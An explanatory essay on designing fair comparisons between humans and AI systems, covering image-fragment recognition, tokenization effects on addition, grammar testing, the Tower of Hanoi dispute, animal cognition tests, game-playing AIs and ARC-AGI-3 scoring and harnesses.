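If 90% of people recognise the first fragment and 20% recognise the second, the gap is 0.7. On the fragments used to compare people with computer vision models, the average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models of the time lacked.

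But the search had found the fragments at which *human* recognition was about to collapse, and there was no reason to expect a program to be near its own limit at the same fragments. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) therefore repeated the search with a network in place of the crowd. The new search cropped or coarsened a picture, kept the version the network recognised best, and continued until the network gave the correct label a probability below 0.5 for every smaller version. On the original pictures, the network's average gap was 0.99. For a picture of a pair of glasses, the probability it gave the correct label fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

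This is strong evidence against the claim that only people have a sharp threshold. Funke and colleagues even used a stricter measure, because they compared the smallest recognisable fragment with the best of its reduced versions, whereas Ullman and colleagues used the worst. But the 0.14 came from older programs and the 0.99 from BagNet-33, a network designed to judge pictures from small patches, so the choice of fragments may not explain the whole change. The gaps for networks and people also measure different things. A network's gap is a fall in one system's confidence, while the human gap is a fall in the proportion of people who recognise the fragment. If every person had an equally abrupt threshold but at slightly different fragments, that proportion would still fall gradually.

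Only part of the original finding still holds, namely that people and networks depend on different fragments. An earlier study with fragments chosen by machine found the reverse of Ullman's pattern, with a fairly large gap for a network and a small one for people. Funke and colleagues remark that, by the original reasoning, people would then be missing something critical for recognition, which is absurd. The networks in these experiments are old, and current systems may have different thresholds. But whatever the network's age, the flaw in the first comparison would recur in any study that finds the hardest cases for one side and then gives those cases to the other.

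### How a long number reaches a language model

Tokens play a part in a language model comparable to that of eyes in a person, because they determine which characters arrive together. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) measured how tokenization affected addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. Both models had a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. Longer numbers were split into groups of three digits starting from the left, whereas people who write numbers with commas group the digits from the right.

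For 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the model received and wrote the groups in the middle column when the numbers had no commas. With commas (8,302,080 and so on), it received and wrote the groups in the right column.

| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

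With commas, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 080 + 456 = 536, then 302 + 529 = 831, then 8 + 3 = 11. Some other sums need a carry from one group to the next, but the groups always line up.

Without commas, the answer's tokens don't line up with the sums of the groups. Adding the groups from the right again gives 0 + 6 = 6, then 208 + 945 = 1153 (153, carry 1), then 830 + 352 + 1 = 1183. These digits are correct, but the answer has one more digit than either number, so every boundary moves by one place and the tokens are 118, 315 and 36 instead of 1183, 153 and 6. The model also had to write 118 before any of the digits to its right.

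Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to solve 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, each after eight solved examples in the same format. Writing the same numbers with commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

Commas probably didn't help just because the models had seen more sums with commas in their training text. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same positions worked about as well, and few people write numbers like 8#302#080. The improvement probably didn't come from the extra tokens giving the models more computation before they answered, either. Separators did not help when they kept the groups as they were, counted from the left, and extra spaces around the plus and equals signs did not make up the difference.

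The errors fit the explanation too. In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 did about equally well in both formats when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers added. When the answer was longer, as in the example, accuracy without commas dropped to 8.25%. In nearly all the failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth, just after the displaced boundary, was wrong. The number of carries, which makes such sums hard for people, had no clear effect.

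GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the examples showed it how to copy the problem out with commas before solving it, it did nearly as well as when it received the commas from the start. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. So the model could regroup digits and add them, but it regrouped only when something in the prompt led it to. Long addition gives current models little trouble, and many models never had this problem because their software makes every digit a separate token.

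The effect also did not shrink steadily as models improved. It was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 than in the March version, then stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, so a check on one version is poor evidence about the next.

### Separating failures to see from failures to reason

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, and both kinds of problem can arise in them at once. In a typical design, one network divides the picture into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. If such a model gives the wrong answer to a question about a circuit diagram, it may have misread which wires meet, or it may have read the diagram correctly and reasoned badly about the current. A researcher can't tell which from the answer alone.

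The most direct check is a perception-only trial, which shows the same picture but asks a question that takes no reasoning. For the circuit, the researcher asks which components the wire from the battery touches. These questions should cover every detail the solution depends on and be hard to answer by guessing. They should be asked in a separate session, because a model that has just been asked about the wires may attend to them better in the real problem. People should get the same trials, because some of them will misread the diagram too.

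In an invented example, a model solves 60 of 100 diagram problems. In the perception trials it reads 70 of the diagrams correctly. It solved 56 of those 70 problems and 4 of the other 30, so 26 of its 40 failures involve a diagram it misread and 14 involve one it read correctly. Misreading may not explain all 26, because crowded diagrams tend to be harder to reason about as well as harder to read, and the model might have failed some of those problems anyway.

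A second format helps to settle that. The researcher describes each circuit in words and asks the original question again. If the model now solves 22 of the 30 problems whose diagrams it misread, its reading was probably the main obstacle. The two checks together narrow down the cause of a failure on the picture:

| Perception questions | Same problem in words | Most likely source of the failure |
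|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Solved | Reading the picture |
| Wrong | Failed | Unclear: possibly both reading and reasoning |
| Right | Solved | Using information that arrives as a picture, or else the description did some of the reasoning |
| Right | Failed | Something after perception, such as reasoning, the instructions or the form of the answer |

Testing in a second format can also expose a false success. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among scattered line segments. The network scored 99.95%, and people scored 88%. When the colour of the lines was changed, the network's score fell almost to chance, while people who saw white lines instead of black scored 91%. The network's high score had depended on properties of the drawings that people ignore.

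Even when perception is ruled out, a failure may have causes other than reasoning, such as a network's size or training. In 2020, Firestone gave an example of a difference between humans and machines that seemed to remain after every fairness check. Nine networks had learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The original experimenters had ruled out poor acuity as the reason. A year later, Funke and colleagues got high accuracy on the same kind of problem from a network without feedback that had more layers and had already been trained on photographs. They used 28,000 training pictures, far fewer than the million in the earlier work. The earlier failure was therefore specific to small networks with a particular training, and is weak evidence about what networks of this general type can learn.

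### When to match the input and when to adapt it

A researcher who finds that the inputs differ can use Firestone's methods either to match them or to adapt them. The retina model matched them by limiting the networks. If the software shrinks a large photograph before the model receives it, researchers can instead limit people by showing them the shrunken version. Matching is the better choice when one side may be using detail that the other never gets.

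Adapting the input, as with the minimal fragments or the commas, suits cases where the format puts one side at a disadvantage unrelated to the claim. It is also riskier, because it can remove part of the work that the test was supposed to measure.

Adding commas to the numbers is harmless if the claim is only that a model can add. If the claim is that it can take any sum as people type it and return the right total, then finding the columns is part of the task, and a researcher who adds the commas has done that part for the model. Having the model copy out the problem with commas first tests that claim better, because the model receives the ordinary digits and has to regroup them itself. Similarly, fragments chosen separately for people and networks can show whether each has a sharp threshold, but not whether both rely on the same features, because each was tested on fragments selected for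 it.

Descriptions of pictures need the most care. A sentence such as "the lamp and the switch lie on the same loop" identifies the relevant objects and states how they are related, which may be the hardest part of the problem. A similar difficulty arises with abstract grid puzzles, which a model can receive either as images or as rows of numbers. A safer description lists every component and connection in a fixed order, including the irrelevant ones, and is written by someone who does not know the answer. Human participants should also try the written version. If their scores rise along with the model's, the description has probably made the problem easier for everyone.

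The dogs' looking times have the same limitation. If a dog looks longer when a screen seems to pass through a solid object, that is good evidence that it expects the object to still be there. The original search task also required the dog to work out from an empty container where the reward must have been left. Showing that dogs can do this still requires a test in which the reward moves out of sight and the dog has to find it.

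## Checking that both sides can give the answer

A subject can perceive a problem correctly, solve it and still fail the test because it can't easily give the answer in the required form. And when a test offers only a few possible answers, two very different subjects will sometimes pick the same one, so their agreement may mean little.

### Strings that gibbons could not pick up

Gibbons were once considered less intelligent than other primates, partly because of a test in which the animal sees several strings on a flat surface and has to pull in the one attached to food. The primatologist Frans de Waal told Mirsky (2016), in *Different Minds*, that the gibbons did nothing. But gibbons have long hands adapted to swinging from branches, which makes it hard for them to pick up a string from a flat surface. In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the ends of the strings so that gibbons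 could grasp them. According to de Waal, they then did as well as other species.

Beck tested four gibbons on several arrangements. In the simplest, a banana was tied to the far end of a string, and the gibbons took about nine seconds to get it. In the hardest, the string ran around a peg, so pulling the correct end moved the food further away at first. All four solved that one too, taking 94 seconds on average.

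These results make the earlier failures poor evidence of low intelligence. They don't prove that the flat strings caused those failures, since Beck did not test the same gibbons with both flat and raised strings. They also don't show that the gibbons understood what the strings did. When a string wasn't attached to the food, all the gibbons pulled it anyway, perhaps because they liked playing with string. They also began by pulling the wrong end in 11 of the 12 trials they solved with the hardest arrangement.

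A new way of responding can also create a new problem. Rumbaugh's clear plastic boxes removed the need for dexterity but may have put gibbons at another disadvantage. Rumbaugh and a colleague, McCormack, suspected that animals that live in trees pay special attention to whatever is directly in front of them, which in this case was the plastic. In 1969 they tested great apes with wire mesh either in front of the objects or behind them. Mesh in front lowered the accuracy of all the chimpanzees, two of the three orangutans and one of the three gorillas. They did not test gibbons this way, so the explanation remains a guess for gibbons.

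### A fixed list of labels

A typical image-recognition network of the 2010s could only choose from a fixed list of about 1,000 labels, such as "bagel" or "school bus", a limit people don't normally have. If it was shown a meaningless pattern of stripes, it couldn't answer "stripes". When researchers generated patterns that a network confidently labelled as familiar objects, the labels looked absurd, but that may have been partly because the network had to choose from the list.

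In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 patterns that had fooled AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, and gave them the network's labels to choose from. In most versions of the experiment, people had to guess which label the network had chosen. In one version, they instead answered the question "What is this?" from a list of 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the proportion of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was high every time.

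Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated how often people agreed with the network. The two measures give very different impressions:

| Labels people could choose from | People who beat chance | Average agreement with the network | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
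| The network's first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| All 48, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| All 48, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |

With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses at random will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues point out that by this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people who chose from all 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images.

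Still, 10% is well above the 2% expected by chance. Much of the agreement came from a few images, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence" that does look like one. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. For many of the others, people seem to have used a rough resemblance to rule out some of the labels. If an image is a round yellow blob, "bagel" is a better guess than "pinwheel", whatever the network may have detected in it.

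This suggests that agreement should depend on the wrong answers on offer, and Dujmović and colleagues tested that. The network labelled one pattern, which contained a glowing orange curve, "volcano". They offered people "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange shape. Across ten images with such alternatives, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, when chance was 25%. With alternatives drawn at random from the 48 labels, agreement was 49.8%. The network, choosing from all 1,000 labels, was more than 99% confident in its answer.

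Neither team's alternative labels were neutral. Dujmović and colleagues picked labels that would tempt a person, while Zhou and Firestone's second experiment used the network's second-choice label, to which the network had given almost no probability. The picture fragments in the previous section had the same problem, in that the items chosen for one side made the other side look different.

The label experiments suggest that a network's answer can seem strange partly because the network cannot answer "none of these", so a strange label alone is weak evidence of strange vision. But equalising the labels did not make people and networks agree on most of the images. Dujmović and colleagues also generated new static-like patterns, which networks again labelled with confidence, and people agreed with those labels no more often than chance. Firestone had cited the label study as a case where a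 fair test reduced a difference between people and machines. The test did reduce the difference, but most of it remained.

Current vision-language models can describe a picture in their own words, so they are limited to a fixed set of answers only when a test imposes one, as multiple-choice tests do. A report that people and a model agree on a multiple-choice test should state the average agreement, the agreement expected by chance, and how the wrong options were selected.

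### Asking about grammar

A language model's ability to write fluent sentences doesn't show whether it can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested this by asking three OpenAI models from 2022 and early 2023, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", followed by a sentence. Each model judged 80 sentences ten times each. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and half were ungrammatical.

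The models were right 57% of the time, barely above chance. None of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Eighty native speakers saw the same question and pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct". They did well on both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

However, the models' errors were skewed toward "yes". The models answered "yes" about 75% of the time, and the model davinci3 did so 89% of the time. A subject that always answers "yes" gets every grammatical sentence right and every ungrammatical one wrong, so it scores 50% overall however much grammar it knows. Davinci3's overall accuracy of 56% and its 89% rate of "yes" answers imply that it answered "yes" to about 95% of the grammatical sentences and about 84% of the ungrammatical ones. It did distinguish between them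 a little, but its strong tendency to answer "yes" hid most of any other ability it had.

The models also changed their answers to repeated sentences more often than people did. Some of this inconsistency arises because the software usually picks each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a 70% probability will then answer "no" in about three runs out of ten. But counting only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence made the bias stronger, with 85% yes-answers.

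Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models could not do this kind of task, and replied that a model would have displayed a warning if it couldn't. This reply is weak, because a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything is failing without any warning. Their better argument is that anyone who treats fluent writing as evidence that a model knows grammar should also accept bad judgements as evidence that it doesn't.

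Bad judgements count as evidence, but how much depends on whether judging sentences is a separate skill from using grammar. For people, it partly is. Speakers who lack formal schooling in their language still know its grammar, but Dentella and colleagues themselves note that this lack can affect their ability to reflect on the language, and that researchers therefore ask them to judge sentences by how they use it.

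### Measuring probability instead

Researchers can test a language model on grammar without asking it questions. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a researcher can feed it a finished sentence and record how probable each token was, given the ones before. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence. The researcher then does the same for a second sentence that differs only in the grammatical feature being tested. The two sentences form a minimal pair, and the model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability.

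Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the pair "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Suppose, with invented numbers and treating each word as one token, that a model assigns these probabilities:

| | "every child" | next word | "studied" | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0000000002 |
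| have | 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.000000000004 |

Both sentences are extremely improbable, as nearly all particular sentences are, but what matters is that the first is 50 times as probable as the second. The words they share contribute equally to both, so in this example the difference comes entirely from "has" and "have". In practice, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the products become too small to handle easily. This doesn't change which sentence is more probable.

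Marvin and Linzen introduced this method to the systematic testing of language models in 2018, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Dentella's sentences and got nearly the opposite result. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models had perfect or near-perfect scores on most of the phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, as in "the trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired won". People were also near chance on those sentences. The difference in probability between the two sentences in a pair also strongly predicted how people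 judged them.

### Why the sentences have to come in pairs

Scoring single sentences and calling the improbable ones ungrammatical doesn't work, though it would be simpler. A sentence can be improbable because it breaks a rule or because people rarely have a reason to say it. "The marmoset sued the accordion" is grammatical but very unlikely, while "she have a dog" is ungrammatical and, given how people type, may well be more likely.

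Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, derived three predictions from the assumption that a sentence's probability depends on both its grammar and its meaning. When a grammatical sentence is paired with an ungrammatical one that means nearly the same thing, their probabilities should be correlated. The difference in probability within each pair should correlate with the difference in human judgements. Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that aren't paired should overlap heavily in probability. All three predictions held in 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Even a model that knows the grammar would be expected to produce the overlap in probability, which some have used to argue that models can't tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

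### People are not scored by probabilities

This method may favour the model, because it can give the model credit for a probability that its answer doesn't reflect. People in Dentella's study had to make a judgement and press a key, and nobody measured preferences they might have had but failed to express.

Part of the complaint is about pairs, because choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one alone, and a general tendency to answer "yes" can't affect the choice. People's scores would probably rise too if they saw the sentences in pairs. So the fair human comparison for a minimal-pair score is people choosing between the same two sentences, not judging them one at a time.

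Pairing doesn't account for everything, though. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2024 study in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models on pairs of sentences in two ways. In one, they numbered the sentences, asked the model which was better English and had it answer "1" or "2". In the other, they compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences. The direct comparison often gave better results. Since the model was choosing between two sentences either way, something about having to answer the question must have made the task harder. Hu and Frank found that such extra demands hurt smaller models and models with less training the most.

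Millière and Rathkopf conclude that Dentella's question is an auxiliary demand, because it lowers performance and the ability to talk about grammar is different from sensitivity to grammar. That holds if the researcher wants to measure sensitivity, but not for a claim such as "this model can check a student's essay for grammatical errors", which requires explicit judgements. Dentella's question is a fair test of that claim, and the models of 2022 failed it. OpenAI has since replaced all three of them, and if Hu and Frank's pattern extends to today's much larger models, asking outright should lower their performance less.

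Psychologists also use indirect measures with people. For example, they record that infants look longer at a floating object and that adults read more slowly when they reach an unexpected word. Comparing a model's probabilities with people's reading times is fairly even-handed, since neither side has to explain anything. It would be unfair to use an indirect measure for the model and an explicit one for people, then report the two scores as if they came from the same test.

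A test of false beliefs can avoid the mismatch by having both sides finish a sentence. In a typical story, someone puts a book in a box and leaves, and while they are away someone else moves it to a basket. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The owner goes to get the book from the..." People write the missing word, and researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "box" and "basket". Sean Trott and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2023), and the model did better than chance but worse than people. Neither side had to answer a question about beliefs, so the gap is hard to attribute to an unfamiliar kind of question. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so its score is little evidence about current models.

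Companies often don't let outsiders see the probabilities that their newest models assign to a text. Researchers can instead ask the model to choose between two options many times, with the options in both orders, so that any bias toward answering "1" over "2" cancels out.

### A puzzle with a thousand moves

Answers can also be too long to give. The best-known dispute about this concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

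To move a stack of n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the player first moves the top n − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest disk, then moves the other n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The method is the same for three disks as for twenty, but the answer grows from 7 moves to 1,048,575.

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested so-called reasoning models on this and three other puzzles. These models, which included versions of Claude and DeepSeek, write out intermediate text before they answer. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. They did well with a few disks, but by about ten disks their accuracy had fallen to zero. Giving them the method in the prompt didn't help. Many readers took this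 as proof that the models weren't really reasoning.

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the full list of moves can exceed the amount of text a model is allowed to produce, and that some models had written that they were cutting the list short for that reason. He also pointed out that the larger versions of another puzzle, which involves ferrying pairs of characters across a river, had no solution, so the models had been marked wrong for failing to solve them. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models he tried did well.

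The point about the river puzzle is correct, but the one about length explains less than it seems to. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, ten disks need roughly 10,000 tokens, and the models were allowed 64,000. Even a model that wrote out all the moves twice, once while reasoning and once in its answer, would not run out of tokens until 12 disks, and the collapse came at fewer disks than that.

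Length can do damage well before the limit, however, because one wrong move spoils the whole answer. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a flawless solution is p raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Flawless at 99.5% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move | Flawless at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
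| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.0001% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would seem to fail suddenly at ten disks, even though its ability was the same as at five. The sharp drop is therefore not evidence that a model stops reasoning at some level of difficulty. The study also had no human baseline, and few people could write out the 1,023 moves that ten disks require without a mistake.

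But the arithmetic doesn't rule out a weakness in the models either. It assumes a constant error rate, whereas Shojaee and colleagues reported that one model could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi yet went wrong after about four in the river puzzle. Something other than the length of the answer must have mattered. Plausibly, the models did better on the Tower of Hanoi because it is a standard programming exercise whose solution appeared many times in their training data.

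*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), a replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, supports each side on a different puzzle. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which should remove the problem of long answers, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. When they used only solvable versions of the river puzzle, models easily solved it with more than 100 pairs of characters.

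Asking for a program instead of a list is not a neutral repair. It removes the long answer, but it also removes the job of carrying out the steps, and a model could reproduce a famous program from memory. Which answer to ask for depends on the claim:

| Claim | Suitable form of answer |
|---|---|
| The model knows the method | A program or a description, checked on several sizes |
| The model can carry out a long procedure reliably | The full list of moves, well within the output limit, scored by the number of correct moves before the first error |
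| The model can plan in an unfamiliar position | The next move from an unusual arrangement of disks, repeated for many arrangements |

By November 2025, a model with the right harness could get past the ten-disk limit. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The harness asked the model for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. The result shows that the model could apply a method one move at a time and that software could catch its occasional errors. It doesn't show that the model could have found the method, because the prompt supplied it. Current models that can run code need less help, since they can write a program of a few lines that prints the whole solution.

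## Comparing people and AI in games and simulated worlds

In a game or a simulated world, a subject acts, sees what happens and acts again, sometimes hundreds of times. An unequal condition can affect every one of those steps, so a small handicap may grow into a large difference in the final score. Five conditions matter most, and each can mislead in either direction:

| Condition | False advantage for the AI | False failure of the AI |
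|---|---|---|
| Speed | It reacts in milliseconds and wins fights that a person understood equally well | It needs ten seconds to choose a move while the game carries on |
| Precision of control | It clicks on exactly the right soldier in a crowd | It can only give coarse steering commands and misses a doorway it has seen |
| View of the world | It reads the whole map while a person has to move a camera | It receives thousands of numbers where a person sees a picture |
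| Memory between steps | It has a perfect log of the game | Software deletes its reasoning after each move |
| Harness | The software contains advice or code that solves part of the problem | The software leaves out features the model normally has |

### Fast games and wide views

Arguments over Dota 2 and StarCraft II, two fast strategy games in which AI systems beat leading professionals in 2018 and 2019, were mainly about the systems' speed, their control and how much of the game they could see. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, received thousands of numbers describing everything its team could see anywhere on the map, whereas a person watching a screen sees one area in detail and has to move the view. In 2018 OpenAI lengthened the system's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, which is closer to a person's, and noticed no change in how it played. This suggests that fast reactions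 explained little of its strength, but the change did not test the effect of its wider view.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, beat two professionals 10–0 in December 2018. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, but this average was misleading because people make many clicks that achieve nothing, while AlphaStar could save its actions for a battle and then make well over 1,000 precise ones a minute. It also saw every visible part of the map at once. A new version that had to move a camera lost a live game to one of the same professionals in January 2019, but it had trained for only a week, so we can't tell from that loss how much the wider view had helped. Later that year, AlphaStar was limited to a camera view and 22 actions in any five seconds, and it still placed above 99.8% of ranked players, which is better evidence of good strategy than the 10–0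 result.

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) list six things that people and AI would need to share for a fair contest. They would need the same input, control over their actions, amount of training, knowledge of the game, computing power and common sense about the world. The paper concludes that only a machine essentially equivalent to a living human could meet all six conditions. AlphaStar, for instance, practised for far longer than any person could. This rules out the claim that it learns as quickly as people, but it could still play as well as they do.

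Researchers now often test general-purpose models in games that wait for the player. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic reported that its model Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. Reaction time doesn't matter in such games, so most arguments are about memory and the harness.

### An arena built on animal experiments

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated arena where AI agents attempt tasks adapted from research on animals. The agent moves around a walled floor, sees the scene from its own position and looks for food, represented by coloured balls. In a detour task, the food is behind a transparent wall, so the agent has to move away from it to reach it. In an object permanence task, the food rolls out of sight and the agent has to go where the food went. The researchers hid the test tasks from entrants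 to a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Later releases, described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), include several thousand ready-made versions of common animal experiments.

Every participant in the Animal-AI Environment controls the same simulated body, so none fails because of its own anatomy. Voudouris, Cheke and colleagues used it to compare 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI agents in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022). The children and the agents did about equally well on basic navigation. The children did significantly better on detours, object permanence and tasks that required finding food by ruling out other places. The children also outperformed the competition's two best entrants. Both groups did poorly on tasks that required tools.

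The similar navigation scores make it less likely that the children won because they were better at steering. This control is imperfect, since a detour requires more steering than a straight run. The children had also spent years among solid objects and may have played other video games, while the agents had learned what they knew from simulations.

Firestone had already objected in 2020 that scores from this kind of test are hard to interpret without performance constraints. A shared arena gives people and AI the same body, but not the same eyesight, memory or control of that body. A gap on the object permanence tasks could come from any of these differences.

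The objection applies even more strongly to the first tests of language models in the arena. In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (2024), Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro pictures of the scene, and the models replied with short written commands to move or turn. The models completed some tasks without special training, but children did better. A model that has to commit to an angle and a distance may locate the food correctly and still walk past it, whereas a child holding down a key can correct course continuously. Tasks with the food in plain view and nothing in the way could show how often that happens to models. All three models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do in the arena.

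### ARC-AGI-3 and the people who tested it

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026 by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, removes most of the difficulty of steering. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The games contain no words or numbers, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

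The foundation recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at a game, lasting at most 30 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it.

This is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, in which people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 12 who tried sp80 did.

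The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people needed. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for such games, gives the formula that the official scoring software applies to each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

"Human actions" is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. A level the AI doesn't complete scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so efficiency on easy levels can't make up for failing the hard ones.

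Suppose a game has five levels, and an AI completes the first three before getting stuck. It matches the human number of actions on levels 1 and 3 but needs twice as many on level 2. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1, 0 and 0, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) ÷ 15 = 30%.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize trial and error, having found in an early preview of the benchmark that random search could beat some games without any reasoning. Very different kinds of play can get the same score. An AI that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, and so might one that plays efficiently but gets stuck halfway. Low scores are also easy to misread. If every game had six levels, an AI that completed only the first level, at human efficiency, in one game out of ten would score about 0.5%.

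That was roughly where models stood at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%.

### The same information in a different form

People and models received the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." People saw a coloured picture, while models received the colour of each of the 4,096 cells as a number. ARC Prize concluded that neither side had an informational advantage. However, the earlier problem of perception remained, because people and models may not have perceived the same information equally well.

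*DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much this mattered by rebuilding five of the public games with short strings of text in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that had scored below 1% at launch, completed every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of actions. This is good evidence that the model could discover hidden rules and use them. It is weaker evidence that the grid was merely an unfair obstacle, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relations that text could not fully reproduce. The text versions may have removed part of what the games were meant to test.

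Memory was a second difference. The launch harness carried a model's visible reply forward to the next turn, but for models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, it did not carry forward the private reasoning that produced the reply. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that after every action the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. If each cell takes two characters, that limit allows about 21 grids.

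OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about one-sixth of the output tokens, when the company changed two settings. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and used "compaction", which summarises old parts of a conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game, cd82, with this harness, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official one.

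The fair comparison is between the 38.3% and the 13.3%, because the 13.3% came from the public games and the 38.3% apparently did too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with two official scores, 7.8% for the same model and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those scores came from 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize shows only to the companies whose models it tests. The two sets of games are not interchangeable. The benchmark's launch paper called the public games easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder.

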